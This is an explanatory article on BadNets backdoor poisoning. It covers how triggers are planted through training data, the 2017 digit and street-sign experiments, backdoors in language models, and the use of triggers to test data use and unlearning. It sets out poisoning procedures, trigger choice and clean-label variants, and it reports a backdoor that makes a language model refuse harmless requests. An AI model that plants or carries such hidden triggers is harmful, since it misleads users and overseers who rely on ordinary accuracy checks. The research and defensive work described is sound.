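# BadNets backdoor poisoning, and its use to test what a model has learned from particular data

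## What a planted trigger is

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a learned rule that links a chosen pattern in the input, called the trigger, to an output set in advance. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed how to plant one in an image classifier through its training data. They stamped a small pattern on some training images, gave those images a label they had chosen, and trained the classifier on the altered dataset. The trained classifier labels ordinary images correctly but gives the chosen label to images with the pattern.

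Gu and colleagues presented this as a security threat, and most later work treats it as one. But a model trained without the stamped images rarely responds to the pattern in this way, so whoever planted the pattern can also test a model for the response and infer whether it was trained on those images. Researchers use the same response to check whether a deletion procedure removed the images' effect, and whether a method for tracing behaviour back to training data finds the stamped images.

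### Fitting a classifier, and what a test set can check

A program that reads handwritten digits might take as input a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, which is a list of 784 brightness values. A neural network, which is a long formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters, uses these values to compute ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The program's answer is the digit with the highest probability.

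Training sets the parameters by means of labelled examples, each an image paired with a digit. A loss function turns the network's answer on each example into a number, small when the network gives the listed label a high probability and large when it does not. Training then searches for the parameters θ that make the total loss over all S examples as small as possible:

minimise over θ: L(F(x₁; θ), y₁) + L(F(x₂; θ), y₂) + … + L(F(xₛ; θ), yₛ)

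Here x is an image, y its label, F the network and L the loss. Nobody can find the exact minimum for a large network, so training makes many small adjustments that each lower the total slightly. The sum gives every example equal weight, regardless of whether its label is true or who supplied it, so an image of a 3 labeled "7" counts as much as any other.

A network could reach a low loss by memorising its training examples, so developers hold back some labelled images as a test set and count how many the trained network gets right. This count is good evidence of how the network will perform on new images from the same source, but not on kinds of images that the test set lacks. Gu and colleagues verified that the bottom right corner is always dark in the images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Two networks could therefore agree on every image with a dark corner, while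 one of them answers "7" whenever the corner pixel is bright. Both would get the same score on the ten thousand MNIST test images, and adding millions more images with dark corners would not separate them. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) therefore conclude in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that accuracy on held-out samples cannot reveal a backdoor.

### Planting a trigger in the digit reader

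Suppose the training set holds 60,000 images of digits. The planter picks 600 at random, makes the bottom-right pixel bright in each, and sets each label to "7", whatever digit the image shows. The bright pixel is the trigger and "7" is the target label. The 600 altered images are the poisoned examples, and the poisoning rate, their share of the training set, is 1%.

Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, write the same thing formally. A function τ inserts the trigger, and the planter replaces each selected pair (x, y) with (τ(x), yₜ), where yₜ is the target label. The planter succeeds if the trained model f satisfies two conditions:

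f(x) = y for ordinary inputs, and f(τ(x)) = yₜ for inputs with the trigger

Some people who plant triggers add poisoned copies and keep the original images, as Gu and colleagues did. The training set then grows to 60,600 images and the poisoning rate falls to just under 1%, which makes little difference here. The distinction between the rate and the number of poisoned examples matters more, because the same 600 images in a training set of six million would be a rate of 0.01%.

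The 600 images show all ten digits, so their pen strokes don't help predict the label "7", but the bright pixel predicts it perfectly. Associating the pixel with "7" lowers the loss on those images without raising it on the other 59,400, none of which has a bright corner. However, anyone who looks through the data will find 3s and 5s labelled "7". Clean-label poisoning avoids this by altering inputs while keeping their correct labels. For the digit reader, the planter would brighten the pixel only on real 7s. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples to work, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy and glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

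Two measurements describe the result of planting a trigger. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network labels correctly. The trigger success rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of triggered test images that receive the target label. To measure it, the planter brightens the corner pixel in the test images and counts how many the network labels as 7.

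A trigger success rate is hard to interpret without a base rate, which is the trigger success rate of a model trained without the poisoned examples. The base rate is often well above zero because about a tenth of the test images really are 7s, which an unpoisoned network classifies as 7s with or without the pixel. It should be near 10% if the researcher counts those images and close to zero if they are excluded.

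### Adversarial examples and other poisoning

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which Vassilev and colleagues define as test inputs modified so that a model misclassifies them. For example, an attacker might take a trained digit classifier and an image of a 3, work out which faint pixel changes would make the model output "7", and apply them. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. The changes usually suit one image and depend on the model, whereas someone planting a backdoor chooses the trigger before training and can then put it on any image.

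Universal adversarial patches, single patterns that fool a clean model on many different inputs, are harder to distinguish from planted triggers. Gao and colleagues call such a patch a "ghost" backdoor, since it exploits a property the model has without any poisoning. They note that the maker of a patch has to search for a pattern that works, while someone planting a trigger can choose any pattern, and that patches succeed much less often, especially when the maker wants one specific wrong answer.

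A planted trigger is useful for studying training data because the experimenter can freely choose the trigger and its label before training. If the finished model links a chosen pixel to a chosen label, the training data is by far the most likely explanation. A patch found by searching a trained model shows only that the model has a weakness, which clean data can also produce. Arbitrary patterns can also disturb a model trained on clean data. In the BadNets work on street signs, a yellow square cut a clean network's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. A wrong answer in the presence of the trigger is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the link from its training data. The model has to give the target label, and do so more often than the base rate.

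Backdoor poisoning is also commonly confused with poisoning that makes a model worse in general. If a saboteur gave random labels to half of the digit images, the network could become bad at recognizing every digit, and its developers would probably notice at the first test. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning and observe that standard performance metrics usually expose it. Someone planting a backdoor, whether for a test or an attack, wants accuracy on clean inputs to stay the same.

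### Influence: the model with the data and the model without it

To say that some data influenced a model is to make a claim about a model that may not exist, the one that the same training procedure would have produced without that data. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, turn this into a definition. The influence of a training example on the answer to a test input is a difference between two probabilities:

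influence = P(correct answer | trained with the example) − P(correct answer | trained without it)

Both are probabilities because training is partly random (in the starting values of the parameters, for example), so two runs on identical data give slightly different networks. The definition can be extended from one example to a group, and from the correct answer to any answer.

Removing a single ordinary example from the training data usually has an effect close to zero. If one unremarkable 3 is removed from MNIST's 60,000 training digits, a newly trained network still reads that 3 correctly, because it learns the same shape from thousands of others. To find exceptions, Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on random 70% portions of MNIST and compared those that had a given example with those that lacked it. Estimating every example's influence directly would have taken millions of training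 runs for a data set of 50,000. In all of MNIST, they found 35 pairs in which a training digit that the networks had to memorise raised accuracy on a test image of the same digit by at least 15 percentage points.

They found more pairs, 1,015, in CIFAR-100, a more varied collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Removing every training example in those pairs lowered accuracy on the whole test set only from 76.1% to 73.5%. They had used thousands of trained networks to identify these examples as influential, so removing a few random examples would have lowered accuracy even less.

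Because of the same redundancy, testing a model on the deleted data is an unreliable way to judge a deletion. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider three cases. If the deleted data is an entire class, say every 7, a model trained without it should fail on all of them. If it is a random selection of clean examples, the model should do about as well on them as before. If it is a set of examples that the original model got wrong, the result can't be predicted. A model can therefore score well on deleted data whether the deletion was perfect or removed nothing. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, found the same problem in federated learning, where several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. A model retrained from scratch without one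 participant's data misclassified only a small subset of that participant's examples.

### Why a trigger makes influence visible

A trigger removes the redundancy. No ordinary image in the digit set has a bright corner pixel, so only the 600 poisoned examples can train a network to output "7" when that pixel is present. The trigger success rate is high when the training set includes those examples and stays at the base rate otherwise. The influence of the poisoned examples on triggered inputs is the first rate minus the second.

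Sommer, Song and colleagues wanted to let people check whether a company had deleted their data. In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020), they measured both figures on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each trigger was four randomly chosen pixels set to full brightness.

| Network's training data | Trigger success rate | Clean accuracy |
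|---|---|---|
| With the marked data | 95.67% | 90.54% |
| Without the marked data | 7.75% | 91.03% (no triggers in training at all) |

The marked data makes a difference of about 88 percentage points on triggered photographs but only half a point on ordinary ones, which could easily be mistaken for variation between training runs. Even a single triggered photograph is informative, because a network trained on the marked data is about twelve times as likely to return the target label as one trained without it.

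The base rate is low because each trigger's owner picked the target label at random. A network trained without the marked data therefore returns that label about as often as chance, which is around 10% with ten classes. Sommer and colleagues found rates of 0.08% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 26.49% on a collection of news articles with four topics. When there are fewer classes, it takes more triggered inputs to tell whether a network was trained on the marked data.

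The success rate measures only whether the network has learned to link the pixel to "7". The poisoned images also contain pen strokes, and the trigger makes it no easier to tell what the network learned from those.

### Removing data and tracing it

Suppose one contributor supplied the 600 poisoned digits and now asks for their removal. Researchers call those 600 the forget set and the remaining 59,400 the retain set, and they commonly report accuracy on each separately, as in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026). The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. It is the standard for judging any other removal method because the forget set did not influence it.

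Retraining a large model takes too much compute to repeat for every deletion request. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing model and aims to make it behave like the retrained one. Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that these methods generally rest on heuristics, which is why they need testing. In the digit reader, a successful method should bring the trigger success rate down to the base rate and leave clean accuracy unchanged.

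Membership inference tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training set. In the basic version, the tester measures the model's loss on the example, or a similar score, and labels the example a member if the loss is below a threshold. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, a 2026 paper, evaluates such scores by the trade-off between members correctly identified and non-members wrongly labelled as members. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) explain that the rate of wrong labels is hard to estimate because it depends on how the model would have behaved without the example, and no outsider can retrain a large commercial model to find out. Markers drawn at random before training avoid this problem because chance alone determines how often a model trained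 without them would appear to recognise the right one.

Data attribution starts from something the model did and scores each training example by how much it contributed. If the digit reader labels a 3 with a bright corner as a "7", a good method should rank the 600 poisoned examples at the top. Whoever planted them knows that this is the right answer, which is unusual in data attribution. Scoring the examples one at a time can still go wrong. The standard definition of influence in *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in machine learning, compares training with and without a single example. If one poisoned digit is removed, the model still learns the same rule from the other 599, so each may score close to zero even though together they account for the whole behaviour.

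## The BadNets experiments of 2017

In 2017, training a large neural network could take weeks on many graphics processors, more than most individuals and many businesses had. Some rented processors, and two days before that year's submission deadline for NIPS, the largest machine learning conference, the price of a 16-processor Amazon machine reached its ceiling of $144 an hour. Others had a cloud service do the training, or downloaded a network that somebody else had already trained. Gu and colleagues set out to show that whoever trains a network can give it a backdoor that the user's usual accuracy check won't detect. They called such a network a BadNet.

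### A user who checks only accuracy

The BadNets threat model, which specifies what the attacker can do and what the victim checks, involves a user and a trainer. The user chooses the network's architecture (the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect) and sends it to the trainer, who returns the parameters. The user doesn't fully trust the trainer, so they measure the network's accuracy on a validation set that the trainer has never had access to. They accept the network if its accuracy reaches a threshold a*, which might come from a contract with the trainer or from a simpler model that the user trained in-house.

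The attacker is the trainer. Let F_adv be the network that the attacker returns and F_honest the one that an honest trainer would have returned. P(x) is 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and l(x) is the label that the attacker wants for x. The attacker has two conditions to meet:

accuracy of F_adv on the validation set ≥ a*

F_adv(x) = l(x) ≠ F_honest(x) for every x with P(x) = 1

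The second condition compares networks with and without the attacker's interference, much as the definition of influence does. Because of this, it is stricter than the version from Corallo and colleagues, which involves only the poisoned network and so counts real 7s with the trigger as successes. In practice no attack works on every input, and researchers report the share of triggered inputs on which it works.

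The attacker may change anything about the training. They can add examples, alter settings such as the learning rate, or write the parameters by hand. They can't change the architecture, because the user specified it and would notice. This rules out the most obvious design, which adds a second network to detect the trigger and an extra layer to override the first network's answer when the second detects it. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether changing only the parameters could make the user's own network do the jobs of both networks.

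In most later work, the person planting the trigger has far less control. Someone who contributes photographs to a dataset can't set the learning rate and may never see the other contributors' data. People who plant a trigger to find out whether a company trained on their data, or deleted it, are in this weaker position, so the BadNets experiments alone don't establish that a trigger would work for them.

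### Earlier and parallel work

A few months after BadNets, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that an attacker could plant a backdoor just by adding examples to the training data. They described BadNets as concurrent work, but thought it unrealistic that its attacker controls both the model and the training data. Their own attacker knows neither the architecture nor the rest of the training set. They tested the attack on face recognition, with around 600,000 images of 1,283 people, and used a pair of sunglasses as one of the triggers. After they added 57 poisoned examples, the network gave the target label to more than 90% of test faces with the sunglasses.

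As a control, Chen and colleagues also tested each network on images with a wrong trigger, such as a different pair of glasses, and none received the target label. Each network had therefore linked the label to one specific pattern rather than to glasses in general. This control is useful to anyone who wants to use a trigger as a marker.

A third group, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), assumed in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* that the attacker can download a trained model but has none of its training data. The attacker searches for a pattern that strongly activates a few chosen neurons, constructs substitute training images by working backwards from the network's outputs, and retrains part of the network to connect those neurons to the target label. An arbitrary logo hardly worked as a trigger in this setting, so the attacker has to derive the trigger from the model. Because the attacker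 plants this backdoor without using the original training data, a response to the trigger would be no evidence of what that data contained.

The idea of hiding a trigger in a neural network predates 2017. Geigel (2013) used a compromised dataset and modified program code to train a network whose weights encoded a malicious program. A specific input then caused the software to treat those weights as a payload. A BadNet, by contrast, needs no modified code when the user runs it, because its parameters alone produce the wrong label.

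Accounts differ on who came first. The NIST (2025) taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues calls BadNets the first backdoor poisoning attack. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes it as the first work on backdoors in image classifiers. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) begins its history with Geigel instead. According to Reese and colleagues, data poisoning, the method BadNets used, is now the most common way to insert a backdoor.

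### Training on stamped copies

Although their threat model allowed much more, Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors mainly by poisoning the training set. The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick a fraction p of the training images at random, where p is greater than 0 and at most 1.
2. Copy each of these images and stamp the trigger on the copy.
3. Give each copy the label that the attacker wants for it.
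4. Add the copies to the training set, leaving the originals in place.
5. Train the network on the enlarged set.

The training set keeps the originals, so it contains some drawings twice. A particular 3 might appear once with a dark corner and the label "3", and once with a bright corner and the label "7". The two images differ only in that corner pixel, so the network can fit both labels only if its answer depends on the pixel.

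Because the copies enlarge the training set, the poisoning rate is lower than p. If the attacker stamps a copy of every image, the rate is only 50%.

During the fifth step of some of the digit attacks, the training error did not converge until Gu and colleagues changed the step size (how far each adjustment moves the parameters) and the batch size (how many examples each adjustment uses). They point out that their attacker is free to change these settings. An attacker who only contributes data has to rely on the settings chosen by whoever trains the model, which may not suit the trigger.

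### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST and a standard network for it. The network has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by two fully connected layers. When trained on unpoisoned data, it classifies 99.5% of clean test digits correctly. Gu and colleagues tried two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place.

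The single-target attack changes the network's answer for only one digit, for example by making it read stamped 1s as 5s. Gu and colleagues ran the attack with the single-pixel trigger for all 90 ordered pairs of different digits. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the honestly trained network's, or about 17 extra mistakes in 10,000 images, and in some cases it was slightly lower. They measured the error on stamped images against the attacker's labels, so a low error means that the attack worked. The highest was 0.09%, for 1s relabeled as 5s, which is a success rate of 99.91%.

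Without the poisoned examples, these attacks would probably almost never succeed. The network trained only on clean data misread just 0.18% of clean 1s as any other digit, and adding one bright pixel in a corner is unlikely to make it read many more of them as 5s. Almost all of the 99.91% success rate is therefore due to the poisoned examples.

The all-to-all attack is harder to learn. The attacker wants the network to classify every stamped digit as the next one up, so that a 3 becomes a 4 and an 8 becomes a 9. The network has to recognise the digit and then change its answer if the pixel is present, whereas an attack that turns every stamped digit into a 7 only requires it to detect the pixel. The network's average error was 0.56% on stamped images and 0.48% on clean ones, compared with 0.50% on clean images for a network trained without poisoned data. Stamped 9s had the highest error,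 at 0.99%, the same as for clean 9s. Many of the failures may therefore be digits that the network misclassifies with or without the pixel. Gu and colleagues also found filters in the network's first layer that seemed to serve only to detect the trigger.

Gu and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned examples, and the expanded version of their paper, published in 2019, gives the rates as 10%, 33% and 50%. As the rate rose, the error on stamped images fell and the error on clean images increased. The attack with this trigger already worked at 10%, which they describe as a relatively small fraction. For MNIST, that still means more than 6,000 poisoned images, over a hundred times as many as Chen and colleagues added to a dataset ten times the size. The experiment does not show whether a lower rate would also work.

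### Street signs

Gu and colleagues acknowledged that a digit reader with a backdoor harms nobody, so for a more realistic case they trained a system to find and classify traffic signs in photographs taken from a car. They used 8,612 images of US signs and a standard object detector called Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that might contain a sign and then labels each one as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign, a warning sign or no sign.

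The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed near the bottom of the sign. The training data included each sign's location in its image, so Gu and colleagues could scale the trigger to the sign. They had no record of the sign's angle and did not adjust for it.

In the single-target version of the attack, stop signs with the trigger should come out as speed-limit signs. These are the results for the honest network and for three BadNets, one for each trigger:

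| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs, correct | 89.7% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Clean speed-limit signs, correct | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Clean warning signs, correct | 91.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Average clean accuracy | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Stop signs with the trigger, labelled speed-limit | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

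The last row has no figure for the honest network, so the table lacks a base rate. A separate test gives an upper limit for the yellow square. The honest network correctly labelled 81.3% of stop signs with the square, so it called at most 18.7% of them speed-limit signs. The poisoned examples therefore raised the rate by at least 71.6 percentage points. Gu and colleagues do not report a matching test for the bomb or the flower.

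The experiments also included three networks trained for a random-target attack, in which each poisoned example gets a wrong label picked at random. On signs with the yellow square, the resulting network's accuracy fell to 1.3%, compared with 82.0% for the honest network. This is surprisingly low, because with three kinds of sign, a network that guessed whenever the square was present would be right about a third of the time. To score so far below chance, the network has to recognise the sign and then avoid the correct answer. This version is less convenient as a marker of training data because there is no single target label to look for, so the tester has to measure a fall in accuracy instead.

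All of these results come from triggers that Gu and colleagues added digitally. To test a physical trigger, they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, photographed it, and gave the picture to the BadNet, which labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The stop sign became the standard illustration of a backdoor, and Krčo and colleagues still open with it in 2026. It is weak evidence because it consists of one sign and one trigger, with no answer from the honest network for comparison.

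Chen and colleagues tested physical triggers more thoroughly. They photographed five friends from five angles each, in real sunglasses and in real reading glasses, and always tested on a person who did not appear in the poisoned photographs. The results varied a lot between people. With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned examples were enough for every photograph of two of the friends to get the target label, but some photographs of the others still did not get it with 200.

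### Clean accuracy by class

Gu and colleagues describe the average clean accuracy of the three single-target networks as comparable to the honest network's, and conclude that all three would pass validation. They report a loss of less than 1% for the yellow square, which fits the 0.7 points in the table. The flower network's accuracy rose slightly, but the bomb network's fell by 2.9 points, and the network trained for the random-target attack with the yellow square lost 3.6. Whether a user would accept these networks depends on the threshold a*. All of them pass at 85%, but the bomb and random-target networks fail at 88%. A user who has outsourced the training also has no honest network for comparison, and might see nothing odd about the bomb network's 87.1%.

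Accuracy on individual classes changed more than the average did. On clean speed-limit signs, which had no trigger, accuracy fell by 5.4 points for the network trained with the yellow square, 3.6 for the flower and 12.0 for the bomb. The bomb network got 23.7% of these signs wrong, about twice the honestly trained network's 11.7%. Accuracy on warning signs rose in all three backdoored networks, which offset part of the loss in the average. The published averages are also higher than the plain mean of the three classes, presumably because warning signs were more common in the test set and so counted for more. If the classes were weighted equally, the bomb network's average accuracy would fall by 4.3 points instead of 2.9.

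One possible explanation is that the poisoned stop signs, all labeled "speed-limit", made that class harder for the network to recognize. But in the random-target attack the poisoned examples had labels from all three classes, and accuracy on clean speed-limit signs still fell by 5.1 points. Some of the change may be ordinary variation between training runs, because the results cover only one network per condition. One table also gives the honest network's accuracy on clean stop signs as 89.7% and another gives it as 87.8%, although the average is the same in both. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little, but a fall of 12 points is harder to dismiss. A user who required at least 80% accuracy for each class would have rejected the bomb network without knowing about triggers.

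## How a network learns a trigger and responds to it

### Traces of the trigger inside the network

The digit reader's first layer has 16 filters, and Gu and colleagues found some that seemed to respond only to the trigger. Each filter is a 5 by 5 grid of weights. At every position in the image, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by these weights, adds the products and an offset, and replaces a negative total with zero.

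The corner pixel comes under a filter only at the filter's last position, where it is multiplied by the bottom-right weight. A filter could detect a bright corner if that weight were large and positive and the other 24 were negative. Its output would be positive when the corner is bright and usually zero over a pen stroke, because a stroke is several pixels wide. Later layers can use this output to raise the target label's score.

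Gu and colleagues found no such filters in the street-sign networks. The signs and the triggers on them appear in the photographs at many sizes and angles, which makes a single fixed filter less useful. They suggest that the network builds its detector over several layers, starting from edges and patches of colour. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained for the random-target attack, however, they found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not change the activity of the other neurons.

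This shows that the neurons' activity goes along with the trigger, but not that it causes the wrong answers. To test whether it does, Gu and colleagues multiplied the neurons' input weights by factors of up to 100, then retrained the network's final layers to read Swedish signs. Accuracy on signs with the trigger fell from 61.6% with the original weights to 30.8% with the largest factor, so the neurons do contribute to the errors on those signs. Strengthening them also reduced accuracy on clean signs, from 74.9% to 59.4%.

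In language models, the trigger is usually a word or phrase, and the model gathers it from several positions in the text using attention heads, which copy information between positions. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces how a trigger makes a model switch to French. About ten heads in the first 10% to 20% of the layers combine the trigger's words into a signal at the last position of the prompt, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal passes through the middle layers in a direction at right angles to the one that represents the language of ordinary text. The last layer then converts it into higher scores for French words.

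*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that similar triggers in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters also had an effect early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. But some of the heads involved also represent French or German in ordinary text, which suggests that the backdoor uses components the model already has. The two findings are compatible, since a shared head could write its result in a separate direction. Together, they mean that a search for language-like signals in the middle layers would miss the trigger, and a search for unusual components might miss it too.

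Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, asked whether different backdoors change a model's internal activity in the same ways. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites this activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and to versions of it with three different backdoors, and noted the ten features that changed most for each backdoor. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors. They then tested these five on other backdoors.

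Suppressing one of the features reduced the success of a trigger that made the model misjudge a text's sentiment by 96%, and of a trigger that made it refuse harmless requests by 44%. Amplifying another feature produced the sentiment errors on 89% of prompts without any trigger, but suppressing that feature made no difference when the trigger was present. A feature can therefore be enough to produce the behaviour even if the trigger doesn't depend on it. Because amplification works without the trigger, the shared features probably represent the planted behaviours, or something common to them, more than the triggers. The effects were weaker for a backdoor that Mahmoud and colleagues wrote directly into the weights instead of training it in.

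### Why training finds the trigger

Training adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and by more if the loss is more sensitive to that weight. A simplified digit reader shows why this quickly picks up a trigger. Suppose it has no hidden layers, only one weight from each pixel to each digit. With the usual loss function, a single training example pushes the weight from the corner pixel to "7" by an amount proportional to

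brightness of the corner pixel × (t − p)

where t is 1 if the example's label is "7" and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that the network currently gives to "7". On the 59,400 ordinary images the corner is dark, so the push is zero. On the 600 poisoned images the corner is bright and the label is "7". An untrained network gives "7" a probability of about 0.1, so each poisoned image pushes the weight up by about 0.9, for a total of 540, and nothing pushes it down. Most other pixels are bright in images of several digits, and the pushes on their weights partly cancel.

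Much the same thing happens in a deep network, though the calculation is more complicated. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) approximates the summed gradient of N poisoned examples as N times a single gradient due to the trigger. The images have only the trigger in common, so only its contribution adds up consistently.

If this is right, a network should fit its poisoned examples early. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* with nine kinds of attack. For each, they poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training photographs, trained a network, and plotted the average loss on poisoned and clean examples separately. The loss fell much faster on the poisoned examples in all nine. For six attacks, including BadNets, it was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training set). The other three were a clean-label attack that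 overlays a faint wave pattern and two attacks that work through the network's internal features. In general, the loss on poisoned examples fell faster for attacks with higher trigger success rates and at higher poisoning rates.

Li and colleagues mention an earlier study that found the opposite, with networks more accurate on clean examples early in training. They point out that it covered only simple BadNets attacks, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the BadNets attack in their own experiment shows the fast fall too. The poisoning rate may also matter, since they found slower learning at lower rates.

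Networks tend to fit poisoned examples early, but the loss curves are averages, and Li and colleagues found that some poisoned examples still had a high loss when most did not. After about 20 epochs, many clean examples also have a low loss. Filtering out low-loss examples is therefore not enough to remove a backdoor. Several later defences still start from the observation that networks fit poisoned examples early, according to *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025).

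Several theoretical papers analyze which triggers are easiest to learn. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) derived upper and lower bounds on a poisoned model's performance on clean and triggered inputs, for any trigger that is the same in every example. According to the theory in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), the most effective trigger changes the input in the direction in which ordinary data vary least. Gu and colleagues' choice of the bottom-right pixel in MNIST images was therefore close to ideal, because that pixel doesn't vary at all in the ordinary images.

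The same paper shows that a stronger trigger in the training data can make the backdoor weaker. It assumes that the trigger's strength is fixed at test time, since a sticker on a real stop sign can only be so large, but that whoever plants the backdoor can choose the strength used in training. The trigger succeeds most often when the training strength is intermediate. A faint trigger may change the weights too little. A very strong one makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that they may have less influence on the model.

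*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) compares a linear model with a network that can learn its own features. Like the simplified digit reader, the linear model can respond to the trigger, but only the feature-learning network develops a separate trigger detector. The backdoor's success depends on the poisoning rate multiplied by the square of the trigger's strength in the linear model, and by the fourth power of that strength in the feature-learning network. Doubling the trigger's strength therefore makes up for a fourfold cut in the poisoning rate in the linear model and a sixteenfold cut in the network. This theory appears to use the same trigger strength in training and at test time, which would explain why a stronger trigger always helps here.

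### Room for a second rule

However easy the rule is to learn, the network has to fit it alongside its ordinary task. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turned this into a theorem about classifiers with two labels. They define a quantity called memorization capacity. Take a family of classifiers and a true rule h* that labels ordinary inputs correctly. The capacity is the largest number k for which there are k separate sets of inputs, X₁ to Xₖ, such that for every way of assigning labels b₁ to bₖ to these sets, some classifier h in the family satisfies

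h(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ

h(x) = h*(x) with probability 1 for ordinary inputs

It counts how many irrelevant sets of inputs a classifier could label arbitrarily while still labelling ordinary inputs correctly. This differs from the memorisation of genuine training examples that Feldman and Zhang measured.

Manoj and Blum prove that some backdoor attack succeeds if the capacity is at least one, and that none does if it is zero. The capacity here counts only sets of inputs that the planter can produce with a trigger. With a capacity of k, the planter can install k triggers at once, each with its own label.

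A linear classifier shows where spare capacity can come from. Suppose it separates 3s from 7s by adding up weighted pixels and checking whether the total is positive. The corner pixel is dark in every ordinary image, so its weight can take any value without changing how those images are classified. If the weight is large enough, a 3 with a bright corner is classified as a 7. More generally, if ordinary inputs occupy only s of the d dimensions, the spare capacity is at least d − s. When d is large enough compared with s, even a random pattern is very likely to work as a trigger, so someone can plant one without knowing what the other data look like.

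The capacity can also be zero. In an example from Manoj and Blum, the classifiers are linear, their boundaries pass through the origin, and ordinary inputs fill a convex region around the origin. Any tilt of the boundary changes the answer for some ordinary inputs, so the classifier can't learn a trigger without changing those answers. But ordinary inputs that cover the whole space don't always prevent a backdoor. If the inputs are points on a line and the classifier may switch between its two labels more often than the task needs, it can use the extra switches to mislabel tiny intervals.

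These results assume a learner that finds a classifier with no errors on the training set. They don't cover the route that gradient descent takes, and they rule out few practical cases, because most modern networks have plenty of spare capacity. It is more useful to know what happens when training discourages a model from using it. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, studied this by adding the poisoned data gradually. They find the weights w that

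minimise: L(clean data; w) + β · L(poisoned data; w) + λ · Ω(w)

The term Ω(w) grows with the size of the weights, and λ sets how heavily training penalises it, which is called regularisation. With β at 0 the model ignores the poisoned data, and with β at 1 each poisoned example counts as much as a clean one. A backdoor learning curve shows how the loss on triggered test inputs changes as β rises from 0 to 1. To summarise it, Cinà and colleagues take the rate of change at the start and rescale it:

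backdoor learning slope = −(2/π) · arctan(change in loss per unit of β, at β = 0)

A slope near 1 means the model learns the trigger as soon as the poisoned data have any weight, and a slope near 0 means it hardly learns the trigger. The rate of change is also the sum of the influence functions between all poisoned training examples and all triggered test inputs. An influence function uses calculus to estimate how much a training example affects the loss on a test input, which avoids retraining the model without that example.

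Cinà and colleagues first tested simple classifiers on two-class problems, such as telling 7s from 1s, with 1,500 training images. The models learned the trigger faster when there were more poisoned examples, when the trigger was larger or more visible, and when regularisation was weaker. With some settings, accuracy on clean images stayed high while the trigger mostly failed, but fewer settings had this result when the trigger was larger or more visible.

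They also tested two deep networks, ResNet18 and ResNet50, on photographs in ten classes. These are the results after ten epochs, with the slope estimated from a small step in β:

| Network | Poisoning rate | Backdoor learning slope | Trigger success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 5% | 0.9955 | 41.6% | 95.9% |
| ResNet50 | 5% | 0.9965 | 72.0% | 97.8% |
| ResNet18 | 15% | 0.9955 | 88.0% | 95.7% |
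| ResNet50 | 15% | 0.9966 | 94.4% | 98.3% |

The slope is of little use here because, for ResNet18, it is the same at both poisoning rates, although the trigger works more than twice as often at the higher one. The success rates are more informative. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the larger network responded to the trigger 30 percentage points more often than the smaller one, while their clean accuracy differed by only two points. A low success rate in a test for a planted trigger may therefore reflect the size of the network or the length of training rather than the absence of the poisoned data.

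### The trigger as an ordinary feature

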